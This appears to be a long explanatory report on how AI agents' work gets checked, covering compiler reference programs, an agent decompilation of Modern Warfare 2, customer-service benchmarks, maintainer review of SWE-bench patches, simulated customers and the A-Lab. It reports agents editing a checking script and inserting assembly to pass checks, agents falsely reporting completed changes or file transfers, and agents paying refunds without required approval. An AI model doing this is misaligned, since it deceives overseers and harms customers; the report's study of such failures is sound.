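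The reference program can also be wrong. In 2011, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs in C compilers, and every compiler they tested had silently miscompiled valid programs. In programs compiled with a version of GCC shipped with the Ubuntu operating system, 1 stored as a signed byte was treated as greater than 255 stored as an unsigned byte. To match this version exactly, an agent would have had to copy the error. Such faults still turn up. *GapForge* (2026), which presents a newer testing tool, reports five failures in a recent version of GCC and seven in LLVM, four of them silent miscompilations.

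With three programs, a tester can take a majority vote, though Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs sometimes share a fault. With only two, the tester can reasonably suspect the newer program first. When one compiler has had decades of use and a new one gets 14 programs in 101 wrong, nearly every difference between them will come from a bug in the new one. As the new compiler improves, a larger share of the remaining differences will come from bugs in the reference or from undefined behaviour, which need more careful investigation.

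### A game that seemed nearly finished

The agents in the compiler project had a good reference program and used it. Agents in another project also had a reference program from the start, but for the first month nobody had defined what counted as matching it.

Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes how he and other enthusiasts had agents decompile a popular first-person shooter, reconstructing its source code from the machine code the publisher sold. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009).

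Three agents reconstructed functions and a fourth reviewed their work. After a month, they had decompiled about 80% of the game. The decompiled game started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and its code was very readable. But much of the code was wrong. The agents had given functions the wrong signatures, meaning the inputs they accept and the results they return, and had used the wrong data types and structure layouts. A structure is a record with several fields, so code that assumes the wrong layout may read the wrong field. In places, the agents had invented logic or left out logic they considered unnecessary. They had also replaced direct reads of the game's settings with table lookups that took far longer.

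Loading a map is a weak outside check, because a map can load even when much of the game is wrong. The reviewer could compare the program with the original game, but it also knew that the team wanted bug fixes and a more modern, portable program, so a difference from the original could be a fault or an improvement. When a worker agent explained a difference in a comment, the reviewer tended to accept the explanation without checking it against the original.

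Heumann concluded that the team had never properly defined "correctness". The team put off modernising the game, focused on reproducing the original behaviour, and set out to build an automatic check that would pass or fail each function.

### Matching the original byte for byte

According to CodeReport Global, the check compiled each reconstructed function with the original compiler tools and compared the resulting bytes with the game's. The same variable can have a different address in the rebuilt game, so the check handled memory addresses separately, verifying that each reference still pointed to the right place.

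This is stricter than comparing behaviour. If a function's instructions are identical and its references lead to equivalent code and data, it behaves the same way on every input, including untried ones. But the comparison can raise false alarms, because two functions that behave identically can compile to different bytes. It also requires the original compiler and settings. A programmer in an online discussion cited by CodeReport Global suggested running both functions in a simulator and comparing their results and memory use. That would accept more correct functions but again cover only the inputs tried.

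Tom's Hardware reported that by October 2026 the agents had reconstructed 99% of the game's functions, and that 83% matched the original. The functions that don't match may still be correct. Heumann said the game was fully playable and estimated that the project had used 600 to 700 billion tokens and cost about €1,200 with subscriptions.

The agents first tried to get around the check. They inserted assembly code, which specifies processor instructions directly and so can reproduce the original bytes without recovering the source code. They also edited the checking script to exclude their own functions. The team moved the check to its automatic build system and used a hash, or digital fingerprint, to detect changes to the script. A reference program is an outside check only if the agent can't alter the comparison or submit part of the reference as its own work.

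Code that compiles to the original bytes without cheating may still not be what the project needs, because it can rely on odd constructions that exist only to trigger a compiler quirk. *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* instead recommends simple code that a developer of the time might plausibly have written, which somebody has to judge by reading the code.

### When people want something different

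TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* credits much of the recent progress in decompiling old games to this kind of pass-or-fail check and to years of earlier work by volunteers. The same approach suits a bank that is moving its overnight processing to a new system and can compare the old and new outputs. It helps little with a product that has no predecessor, or with the parts of a replacement that are meant to be new.

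If the bank in the earlier example had decided to abolish its overdraft fee, the comparison would show a difference at every overdraft, and an agent told to remove all differences would put the fee back. The bank could avoid this by listing the intended changes and their expected results beforehand, and having the agent investigate only differences that the list doesn't explain. Heumann's team did something similar by reproducing the original first and leaving improvements until later.

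An existing program's mistakes are sometimes worth copying. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year because Microsoft wanted it to handle dates the same way as an earlier spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, which had the same error. An agent writing a spreadsheet that must open old Excel files should reproduce the error, but an agent writing a calendar should not. Running Excel would give both agents the same answer, so to decide whether to copy it, they would have to ask someone what the new program is for.

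## Customer-service agents and the records they leave behind

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with the example of a traveller who asks a hotel company's support agent for a quiet room. The agent looks up the reservation and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty, and the traveller finds out at check-in. Anyone who read only the conversation would think the agent had done its work.

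The agents in the earlier cases wrote programs, which a checker can run. A customer-service agent instead holds a conversation and changes a company's records, such as bookings, refunds and support tickets. The conversation contains only the agent's own account of what it did, but someone can check the company's database to see whether a customer's request went through.

ThinkingBox-Bench, which Microsoft released in August 2026, has 507 tasks of this kind. They are set in five fictional organisations: an online shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk.

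### Grading the records

Every attempt at a task starts from a fresh copy of the same records, so changes made in one attempt can't affect the next. In the quiet-room task, the list of special requests starts empty and a support ticket is open. By the end, the booking must contain the request, and the ticket must be marked "solved" with the right resolution.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the benchmark, describes the rest of the set-up. The agent gets the company's policy, which can run to more than 3,000 words, and about 30 tools for reading and changing records. A second model plays the customer. The customer's opening message is fixed and often leaves something out, and the model supplies further facts, such as the booking reference, only when the agent asks. Unlike some real customers, the simulated one always cooperates and never changes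 its mind.

A program then compares the final database with the one the task's designers expected. The attempt fails if the database has a wrong value (such as a refund of the wrong amount), a missing change (such as the empty field in the quiet-room example), or an extra change (such as a duplicate ticket or an edit to another customer's booking). The order of the tool calls doesn't matter, so an agent may look up the ticket before the booking or retry a failed search. In 30 tasks, a model also checks a narrow point about the agent's final message, such as whether the agent told the traveller that a quiet room wasn't guaranteed.

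Extra changes are easy to overlook because a check may cover only the records that should have changed. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) graded agents on replicas of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. They copied every table before and after the agent's work and listed every entry the agent had added, deleted or modified. A company could make a similar list for live work without knowing the right final state in advance, though it would have to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's.

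Grading by final state misses some faults. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the agent's messages don't count towards the grade, so an agent that changes the right records and then misinforms the customer still passes. *Willful Disobedience*, which presents a tool for examining agents' work logs, warns that benchmarks based only on outcomes can also miss unsafe tool use and broken rules. For example, if a caller is genuine, an agent that forgets to verify their identity may leave the same records as one that remembers.

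### One attempt and twenty attempts

Microsoft first ran 12 models 20 times on each task, and Li and colleagues expanded the comparison to 18 models. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* adds Claude Opus 5.5. The main score is the share of all 10,140 attempts that passed. A second measure is the number of tasks that a model passed on all 20 attempts.

| Model | Attempts passed | Retail attempts passed | Attempts passed in weakest area | Tasks passed on all 20 attempts |
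|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.16% | 80.97% | 54.28% (travel) | 241 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 80.71% | 49.95% (travel) | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 76.33% | 54.60% (consulting) | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 67.65% | 57.52% (consulting) | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.73% | 46.55% (insurance) | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 82.24% | 41.35% (bank) | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 64.03% | 45.69% (consulting) | 38 |

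Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.4 are less than two points apart on average, too little to rank them with confidence. But the number of tasks passed on all 20 attempts was nearly twice as high for Claude Opus 5.5. If GPT-5.4 had a 65% chance of passing each task, it would pass almost none of them 20 times in a row (0.65²⁰ is about 0.0002). It passed 128 tasks on all 20 attempts, so its chances must vary greatly between tasks. It never passed 45 and was inconsistent on the other 334. Claude Opus 5 never passed 106 tasks and was inconsistent on only 160.

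The second measure is demanding, since an agent that succeeds on a task 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of passing it 20 times in a row, but Microsoft considers it the more relevant figure for an agent that changes records without review. Kimi-K3 passed 476 tasks at least once, more than any other model. Passing once might be good enough if a person reviewed every result and could ask for another attempt. However, each attempt in the benchmark starts from clean records, while a new attempt on a live system would start with any changes the failed one had made.

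A model that fails the same task 20 times out of 20 has more likely misunderstood something than slipped every time. Asking it to try again probably wouldn't help.

### Failures that look finished

Li and colleagues also examined how many failures could be seen without checking the records. Across 12 models, 79,853 of 121,680 attempts failed. In 67% of the failures, the agent had called at least one tool that changes records, its last tool call had returned no explicit error, and its closing message asked the customer nothing. Yet the database differed from the expected one in nearly all failed attempts. It contained a wrong value in 78% of them and an unwanted extra change in 43%, and it lacked a required change in 25%.

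Together, the 12 models failed about two attempts in three, so the weaker ones contributed most of these failures, and the best models' failures may look different. The grading is also strict. In one attempt, the agent accurately answered a customer's question about the status of a ticket for a missing parcel, but it failed because it left the ticket open. The policy required it to put the ticket on hold during the carrier's investigation.

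To find out what went wrong, Li and colleagues gave each failed attempt one of four labels. On average, 79.9% of a model's failures involved a tool problem that the agent didn't recover from, such as an error message or a search that found nothing. In one case, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal system asked for permission to make changes. When the agent tried to grant this permission, the tool returned an error because the employee already had access. The agent should have removed the read-only access first. Instead, it told the employee that it had made the upgrade.

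In another 10.3% of failures, the tools worked but the agent made the wrong change. In 7.0% the agent ended with an incomplete or contradictory reply, and in 2.9% it never attempted the required change. These figures don't show how often agents misread a policy, because Li and colleagues applied the labels in a fixed order, starting with tool problems. An attempt with both an unrecovered tool error and a misread policy therefore counts as a tool problem.

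### Reading a record back

Microsoft advises that agents verify the records before they report success. The simplest way is to reread a record after writing it. In the quiet-room case, the agent would have found the empty field this way and could have tried again.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking after every tool action whether the intended change was made. The result can be yes, no, or inconclusive. The check only reads data, so an agent can repeat it safely. The inconclusive result is needed because some systems take a while to show an update. An agent that mistook a delayed refund for a failed one might refund the customer twice.

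Agents often don't check what a service has stored unless told to. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks on small calendar, to-do and mail services. After an agent had completed a task, the service changed without notice. For instance, the calendar's "attendees" field became "guests". Many agents repeated their old call, and the service accepted it, ignored the unknown field and stored an event without participants. Only 46% of attempts succeeded after such changes, even though the current documentation could be found with one search. When the researchers added an instruction to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch, 91% succeeded. The agents still made the wrong call first, but then noticed the mistake. They needed 6.5 model calls per task, compared with 2.9 for agents whose service hadn't changed.

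Reading back the stored record also helped when the documentation didn't contain the answer. In one service, the number for the highest priority changed from 1 to 4, but the documentation gave only the range. Across several changes of this kind, telling agents to consult the documentation left their success rate at 25%, while telling them to read back the record raised it from 23% to 69%. The records showed the result in words, such as "Highest", so an agent could see what its number had meant.

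Showing an agent the stored record doesn't guarantee that it will correct an error. When Xu and colleagues had the services return the stored record automatically after each write, success rose from 45% to only 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record that showed the error but didn't write again.

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, found the same problem on a live data-storage service. Agents using seven models had to copy a file to another site within 30 seconds and confirm that it had arrived. They missed the deadline in 23 of 56 attempts but reported success in 21 of those. In 20 of the 21, the agent had read something back first:

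- In six attempts, the agent saw that nothing had arrived and reported success anyway.
- In five, it took the successful submission of the transfer job as proof of arrival.
- In four, it read the total size of the folder instead of the size of the file.
- In five, the file did arrive, but after the deadline.

Orzechowski and colleagues then used a separate program, instead of the agent, to decide when the agent's report could go out. The program checked for the file every three seconds and released the report only once the file was there. Otherwise it waited or sent the agent back to try again. In 112 new attempts, half of them with a deliberate delay in the transfer, the program accepted 109 reports, and later observations contradicted none of them. This added 5% to 17% to the cost of running the two models whose charges the researchers recorded. Someone has to specify in advance what the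 records should show, which is easy for a file copy and harder for a customer's complaint.

### A missing request and an unapproved refund

An invented conversation that combines two of Microsoft's examples shows where reading back stops working. A traveller with a $1,450 booking asks for a quiet room, and also to move from a suite to a cheaper deluxe room and get the $300 difference back. Company policy requires a manager's approval before such a room change, but the agent misreads the policy, changes the room and pays the refund. The quiet-room request never reaches the database.

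| Record | What the agent meant to write | What it reads back | What should be there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special requests | Quiet room | Nothing | Quiet room |
| Room | Deluxe | Deluxe | Suite, until a manager approves |
| Refund | $300 | $300 | None, until a manager approves |

Comparing the records with what it meant to write lets the agent find the missing special request and add it. The comparison doesn't reveal the mistakes in the room and the refund, because those records match what the agent wrongly intended. Rereading the refund record would only confirm that the agent had paid it.

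Agents do make this second kind of mistake. Microsoft reports that in the benchmark's version of the room change, Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking and refunded money without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. In an insurance task that Li and colleagues describe, a customer asked for more time to make an overdue payment. The policy allowed her two such arrangements in 12 months. The agent looked up her history and found that she had already had two, but it granted a third. The billing tool then returned the new total of three, and the agent included that total when it told the customer her request had been granted.

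Before releasing the wrongly granted refund, a program could search the company's records for a manager's approval of this particular change and would find none. If only managers can create approvals, the agent can't produce one by misreading the policy. The insurer's billing system could likewise compare the number of past arrangements with the limit and refuse the third. Whoever turns the policy into a rule for the program might also misread it, but the company can review that rule once and then apply it to every request. The check should come before the payment, since recovering money from a customer is harder than adding a line to a booking.

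Without such a program, a second copy of the model could reread the policy and the conversation in a fresh context, but the model makes the same mistake in 15 of 20 attempts, so the copy is likely to approve the refund too. A manager would be a better checker and could also decide cases that the policy doesn't cover.

Companies can also use correct records to train the agent beforehand. Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B on other tasks, rewarding it only when the final state was right. Afterwards the model left the $1,450 booking and its payments alone in all 20 attempts, and the number of benchmark tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107. It still failed at least once on the other 400. Microsoft cautions that such training rewards only what the checks cover, so if the people who designed the checks had forgotten the approval rule, the model could have earned its reward by paying the refund.

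## What maintainers and users see that tests do not

A program can check a refund against a company's rule only if somebody has written the rule down. People also want many things that nobody has written down, and an agent can learn about those only from the people themselves. For a change to an open-source program, these people include the maintainers, who decide whether to accept the change and have to work with the code afterwards. For a customer-service agent, they are the customers. Researchers have found that both groups' verdicts often differ from agents' automatic scores.

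### Four maintainers and 296 patches

A task in SWE-bench Verified counts as solved if the agent's patch passes the hidden tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, investigated whether the projects' maintainers would accept such patches. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest.

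The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally would. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch, and it mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged.

Hiding the authorship matters because reviewers treat AI-written code differently. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, respondents were less willing to accept an AI-written change without further explanation, even when it had passed the automated checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents gave the AI-written version a lower rating and 21 gave it a higher one. The question about AI always came second and was worded differently, so these figures probably exaggerate the effect. METR's reviewers may still have guessed some authors from the code's style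 or recognised patches that their own project had merged.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. They rated about 85% of these patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably close calls. Some of their rejections of agent patches will be close calls too.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, 60 of its patches pass the hidden tests, and the maintainers accept 34. The acceptance rate is 26 points below the pass rate. But if all 100 patches had been as good as the human ones, the maintainers would have accepted only about 68. The agent's adjusted acceptance rate is therefore 34/68, or 50%, which is 10 points below the pass rate. The pass rate stays at 60% because all the human patches pass the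 tests.

In the real data, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after. These two gaps imply the approximate averages below.

| | Pass the hidden tests | Accepted by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Human patches | 100% | 68% |
| Agents' patches | 58% | 23% |
| Agents' patches, adjusted | 58% | 33% |

METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't account for that uncertainty. The average gap would be about 16 points if the true rate were 54% and about 29 if it were 80%. The gap varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its large gap may reflect that person's standards as much as the project's.

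### Why the maintainers rejected patches

| Main reason | What was wrong | Did the agent misunderstand the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch did not fix the reported problem, or had bugs | Possibly, though it may have made a slip |
| Damage to other code | The patch broke something else in the project | Possibly not, though it may have misunderstood the surrounding code |
| Code quality | The code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions | Usually not |

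The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its patches that passed without properly fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests fell short only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models by the maintainers' standards. A score that combines all these rejections therefore overstates how often agents misunderstood the task.

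Objections to code quality can be about future bugs as well as taste. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to write a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and wrote the others directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed the helper to send warnings to a different place, only the first line would go there. The project's maintainer had made this a reason to block the agent's change. In Krentsel and colleagues' terms, it is a requirement gap, because the instructions asked for the helper in every warning but didn't mention the later lines.

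Maintainers also miss things. They merged some of the ineffective performance changes in *Merged, Not Measured*. In 17 of the 28 merged cases with tests to examine, the tests also passed on the old code. This is normal for correctness tests, but it meant the tests gave maintainers no evidence that the change made anything faster. Reading code is a poor way to judge its speed, so the maintainers would have done better to measure it.

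### First drafts and newer models

METR's agents had one attempt at each task and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The reviewers also lacked their usual automated checks, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. However, METR asked the reviewers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

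An earlier pilot, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, gives a rough idea of how much work such patches still need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects and passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff examined 15 of the patches, including four that had passed the tests, and found none that a project could merge without changes. Only one of those four had a fault in its core functionality, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four acceptable, compared with the 1.3 hours per task that the original developers had taken.

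All of these models are now old, and the closest results for newer ones come from benchmarks that grade code quality automatically. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, which has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, Claude Opus 5.5 solves 61.8% of the tasks by basic criteria but 39.3% when quality also counts. The figures for GPT-6 Astra are 60% and 36.8%. Snorkel AI adapts its behavioural tests to each submitted solution, and a separate judge scores qualities such as whether the patch avoids unnecessary changes and fits the existing code. The drops are close to METR's 24 points, though that may be a coincidence because the tasks and standards are different. They do suggest that a gap remains with much stronger models.

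Lu and colleagues work at Cognition, a company that sells coding agents. For their benchmark, maintainers wrote down the conditions under which they would accept a change to their own projects. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to a new version, so that score is out of date, but the time the method took is still informative. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of 150 tasks. That may be reasonable for a benchmark that will grade many models, but not for specifying a change that a developer could make in an hour.

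### Tests that reject valid work

The tests discussed so far were too lenient, but hidden tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks (about 82), which means at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed.

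In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the solution that didn't matter. One task was to change Pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a solution that did the same job with a differently named function would fail with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the description didn't specify. One change to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the agent mentioned only one.

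These figures seem to conflict with METR's, but OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, which is where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. When it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, it found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch, though the 31 weren't a random sample. If the tests wrongly rejected more patches than METR assumed, its 24-point gap is somewhat too large.

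Passing a faulty test can be misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a particular new parameter for Django, a framework for building websites, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. Because it had information that wasn't in the task, its success is weak evidence of how it would handle an equally vague request from a private company.

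OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Weak tests, which let incomplete work through, were the most common fault in 9.4% of tasks according to the engineers, but in only 4.1% according to the agents.

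An agent that fails an outside test should consider that the test may be wrong, particularly if it demands something the task never mentioned. But the agent shouldn't simply dismiss the test, because people may want the missing detail. Someone who knows why the test exists can settle the question.

### Simulated and real customers

Benchmarks for customer-service agents, like ThinkingBox-Bench, usually simulate the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much using simulated customers instead of real ones matters on τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from airline and retail customers and a program checks the final database.

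In one study, 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks, following the same written instructions that a simulator would get. The study also ran the tasks with 31 models as the customer. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% at best.

The simulators made the agent's job easier. A real customer might open with "I need help with a return" and leave the agent to ask for details, while a simulator tended to give a name, email address and order number all at once. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were also less polite and complained more openly. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one simulator to behave more like the people in the study, it became more like them in some respects but less like them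 overall.

Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria carry out 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose the tasks by running each one five times with a simulated customer and taking three for each number of successes, from zero to five.

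| Agent's success with simulated customers | Agent's success with people in the United States |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 39.0% |
| 50% (average of all 18 tasks) | 45.2% |

The averages are fairly close because large errors in opposite directions offset each other. Chance explains part of the error for the 0% group. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ is 0.33), so some tasks in that group were probably easier than they looked. Chance is a weaker explanation for the 60% group, since luck in five runs could have pushed a task's score up or down.

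The results also depended on who the customer was. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 participants. A company that tested its agent only with simulated customers would probably not notice these differences.

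### When the customer and the database disagree

Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had completed the task. In 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check, the participant thought the agent had succeeded. In 33% of those that passed, the participant thought it had failed or only partly succeeded. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the automatic check misses much of what matters to users.

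That is probably true of the second group. The database can be correct after a tiresome conversation, or after the agent has refused a request without explaining why. The first group is harder to interpret. The check may have been too strict, or there may have been another acceptable way to resolve the request. Or the participant may have believed an agent that was wrong, like the traveller who was told about a quiet room that was never added to the booking. Customers know what they wanted and how the agent treated them, but they can't see the company's records and don't know all of its policies. Someone who receives an unapproved refund is also unlikely to complain.

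A company therefore needs to check the records to see what the agent did and ask customers whether it helped. A model is a poor substitute for the customers here too. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, its ratings were considerably higher than the participants' for how human-like the agent was, and also higher for willingness to use it again.

The main drawback of testing with people is the time it takes them. Seshadri and colleagues expected a participant to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At a little over nine minutes per task, running τ-bench's 165 tasks once would take about 26 hours. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then giving people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. However, the participants in both studies were playing a role and had no parcel or flight of their own at stake.

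### Changes that were expected to help

A company with a live product can observe people using it for their own purposes. In a controlled online experiment, it randomly shows some users the old version and others a new one, then compares what they do, such as how many complete a purchase. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce is very likely due to the change.

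Such experiments often show that a change doesn't have the effect its designers expected. Ron Kohavi, who ran Microsoft's experimentation group, and Stefan Thomke reported in the Harvard Business Review in 2017 that about a third of the changes Microsoft tested had helped, a third had made no difference and a third had done harm. At Google and at Microsoft's search engine Bing, only 10% to 20% had positive results. These figures predate AI agents and come from products that teams had been improving for years, so the easy gains were probably gone, and a new product might do better. Still, experienced people had thought these changes worth building and testing, and the code presumably did what they intended.

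An agent's tests can confirm that a redesigned checkout page works, but not that more people will complete their purchases. A product manager's approval is also weak evidence of that if experienced teams are right about such changes only a third of the time or less.

Measuring a small effect in an experiment takes many users. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² people, where *p* is the current rate and *d* is the smallest change worth detecting. To detect a rise from 5% to 5.5% in the share of visitors who buy something, a shop would need about 30,400 visitors in each group. The experiment takes almost none of any one person's time, but if the change is harmful, 30,400 people get the worse version. A firm with a few hundred customers can't run such an experiment, and would learn more by watching five of them try to place an order.

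### Asking first or observing afterwards

Asking works best when the answer is a decision somebody can make without seeing the finished work. A bank's manager can say whether the new program should keep the overdraft fee. Watching people is better when the answer depends on how they will react, which they often can't predict. Users of Anthropic's game maker could hardly have warned the agent that they wouldn't realise they had to create sprites before filling a level.

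Before asking, an agent should look for the answer itself. In its second audit, OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each project's code so that they could separate ordinary ambiguity, which nearby code and conventions often resolve, from requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. The same distinction helps an agent decide when to ask. It can usually learn how a project formats its error messages by reading a few of them, but it could not have learned from SymPy's code that the person requesting one repair expected two others as well.

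An agent should ask a question when answering it would take less of people's time than they could expect to lose if the agent guessed. If an answer takes *q* minutes, a wrong guess takes *c* minutes to fix, and the guess has a probability *p* of being wrong, the agent should ask when *q* < *pc*. METR's pilot provides a rough value for *c*. The 11 patches that failed the tests all had faults in their core functionality, and the averages METR reports imply about 48 minutes of repair for each. If answering a question takes three minutes (an invented figure), asking saves time on average when the guess has more than about a 6% chance of being wrong.

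The estimate of 48 minutes is uncertain, because METR's staff judged the repair times by eye and not all of the faults came from misunderstandings. An agent could also do the repair, and a person would only have to review the work again, but even that takes time. In *CHIA* (2026), agents repaired faults in CIRCT, an open-source set of tools for designing computer chips. A graduate student new to the project needed about an hour per fault to review the changes before submitting them. But ten questions at three minutes each would take half an hour, so the agent should ask only those whose answers could change what it does.

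The formula can't help an agent that doesn't realise it is guessing. An agent that is certain every fourth year is a leap year will set *p* to zero and never ask. A checker that hasn't seen the work may be better placed to raise the question, as Sion and April's checker was with the empty payment key. Someone could have answered that question in a minute, before the agent wrote any code.

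## Laboratory results checked by independent measurement

An agent has to measure a powder to find out what it is made of, and a person or a program then has to interpret the results. If the interpretation rests on the same assumption as the experiment, the measurement can confirm a mistake, much as a test the agent wrote itself can.

### The A-Lab

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

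The A-Lab was a set of specialised programs rather than a single AI model with tools, but it worked in a similar loop. Its targets came from the Materials Project, a database of compounds with calculated properties. The team chose entries marked "theoretical", meaning they were missing from the main database of known inorganic crystals. Models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine. If the software estimated that more than half of the product was the target, the attempt counted as a success. Otherwise, another program used the results so far to choose a new recipe.

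### What an X-ray pattern can show

The atoms in a crystal lie in regularly repeating layers. X-rays scattered from successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, so a graph of intensity against angle has sharp peaks. Layers a distance *d* apart give a peak when 2*d* sin θ = λ, where λ is the wavelength of the X-rays and 2θ is the angle by which they change direction. The positions of the peaks therefore depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend largely on how many electrons the atoms have.

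To identify a compound, a chemist calculates the diffraction pattern that a suspected structure would give, then adjusts details of the structure, such as its spacing, until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. Chemists call this Rietveld refinement. A good fit shows that the structure could have produced the pattern, but a different structure may fit just as well.

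At the A-Lab, a neural network compared each pattern with simulated patterns of known compounds and the target, and a second program then did the refinement. The software had no experimental reports of the targets, so it took their structures from the Materials Project. That database contains only ordered structures, in which each element has its own positions. In real crystals, two similar metals often share positions at random, which chemists call disorder. Disorder is hard to calculate because it puts a fraction of an atom in each position.

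The A-Lab used calculated structures both to choose its targets and to check whether it had made them. If chemists had already made a disordered version of a target, the software was likely to misidentify that known material as the new compound.

### The outside chemists' analysis

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised problems with the paper soon after it appeared (Chemistry World, 2024). He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others on a full analysis, published as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It covers 43 products, including two the A-Lab's team had obtained only by regrinding and reheating samples themselves. Leeman and colleagues concluded that none of the 43 was new. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 products the A-Lab's team had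 classed as full successes.

| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was very poor, often with large peaks left unexplained | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

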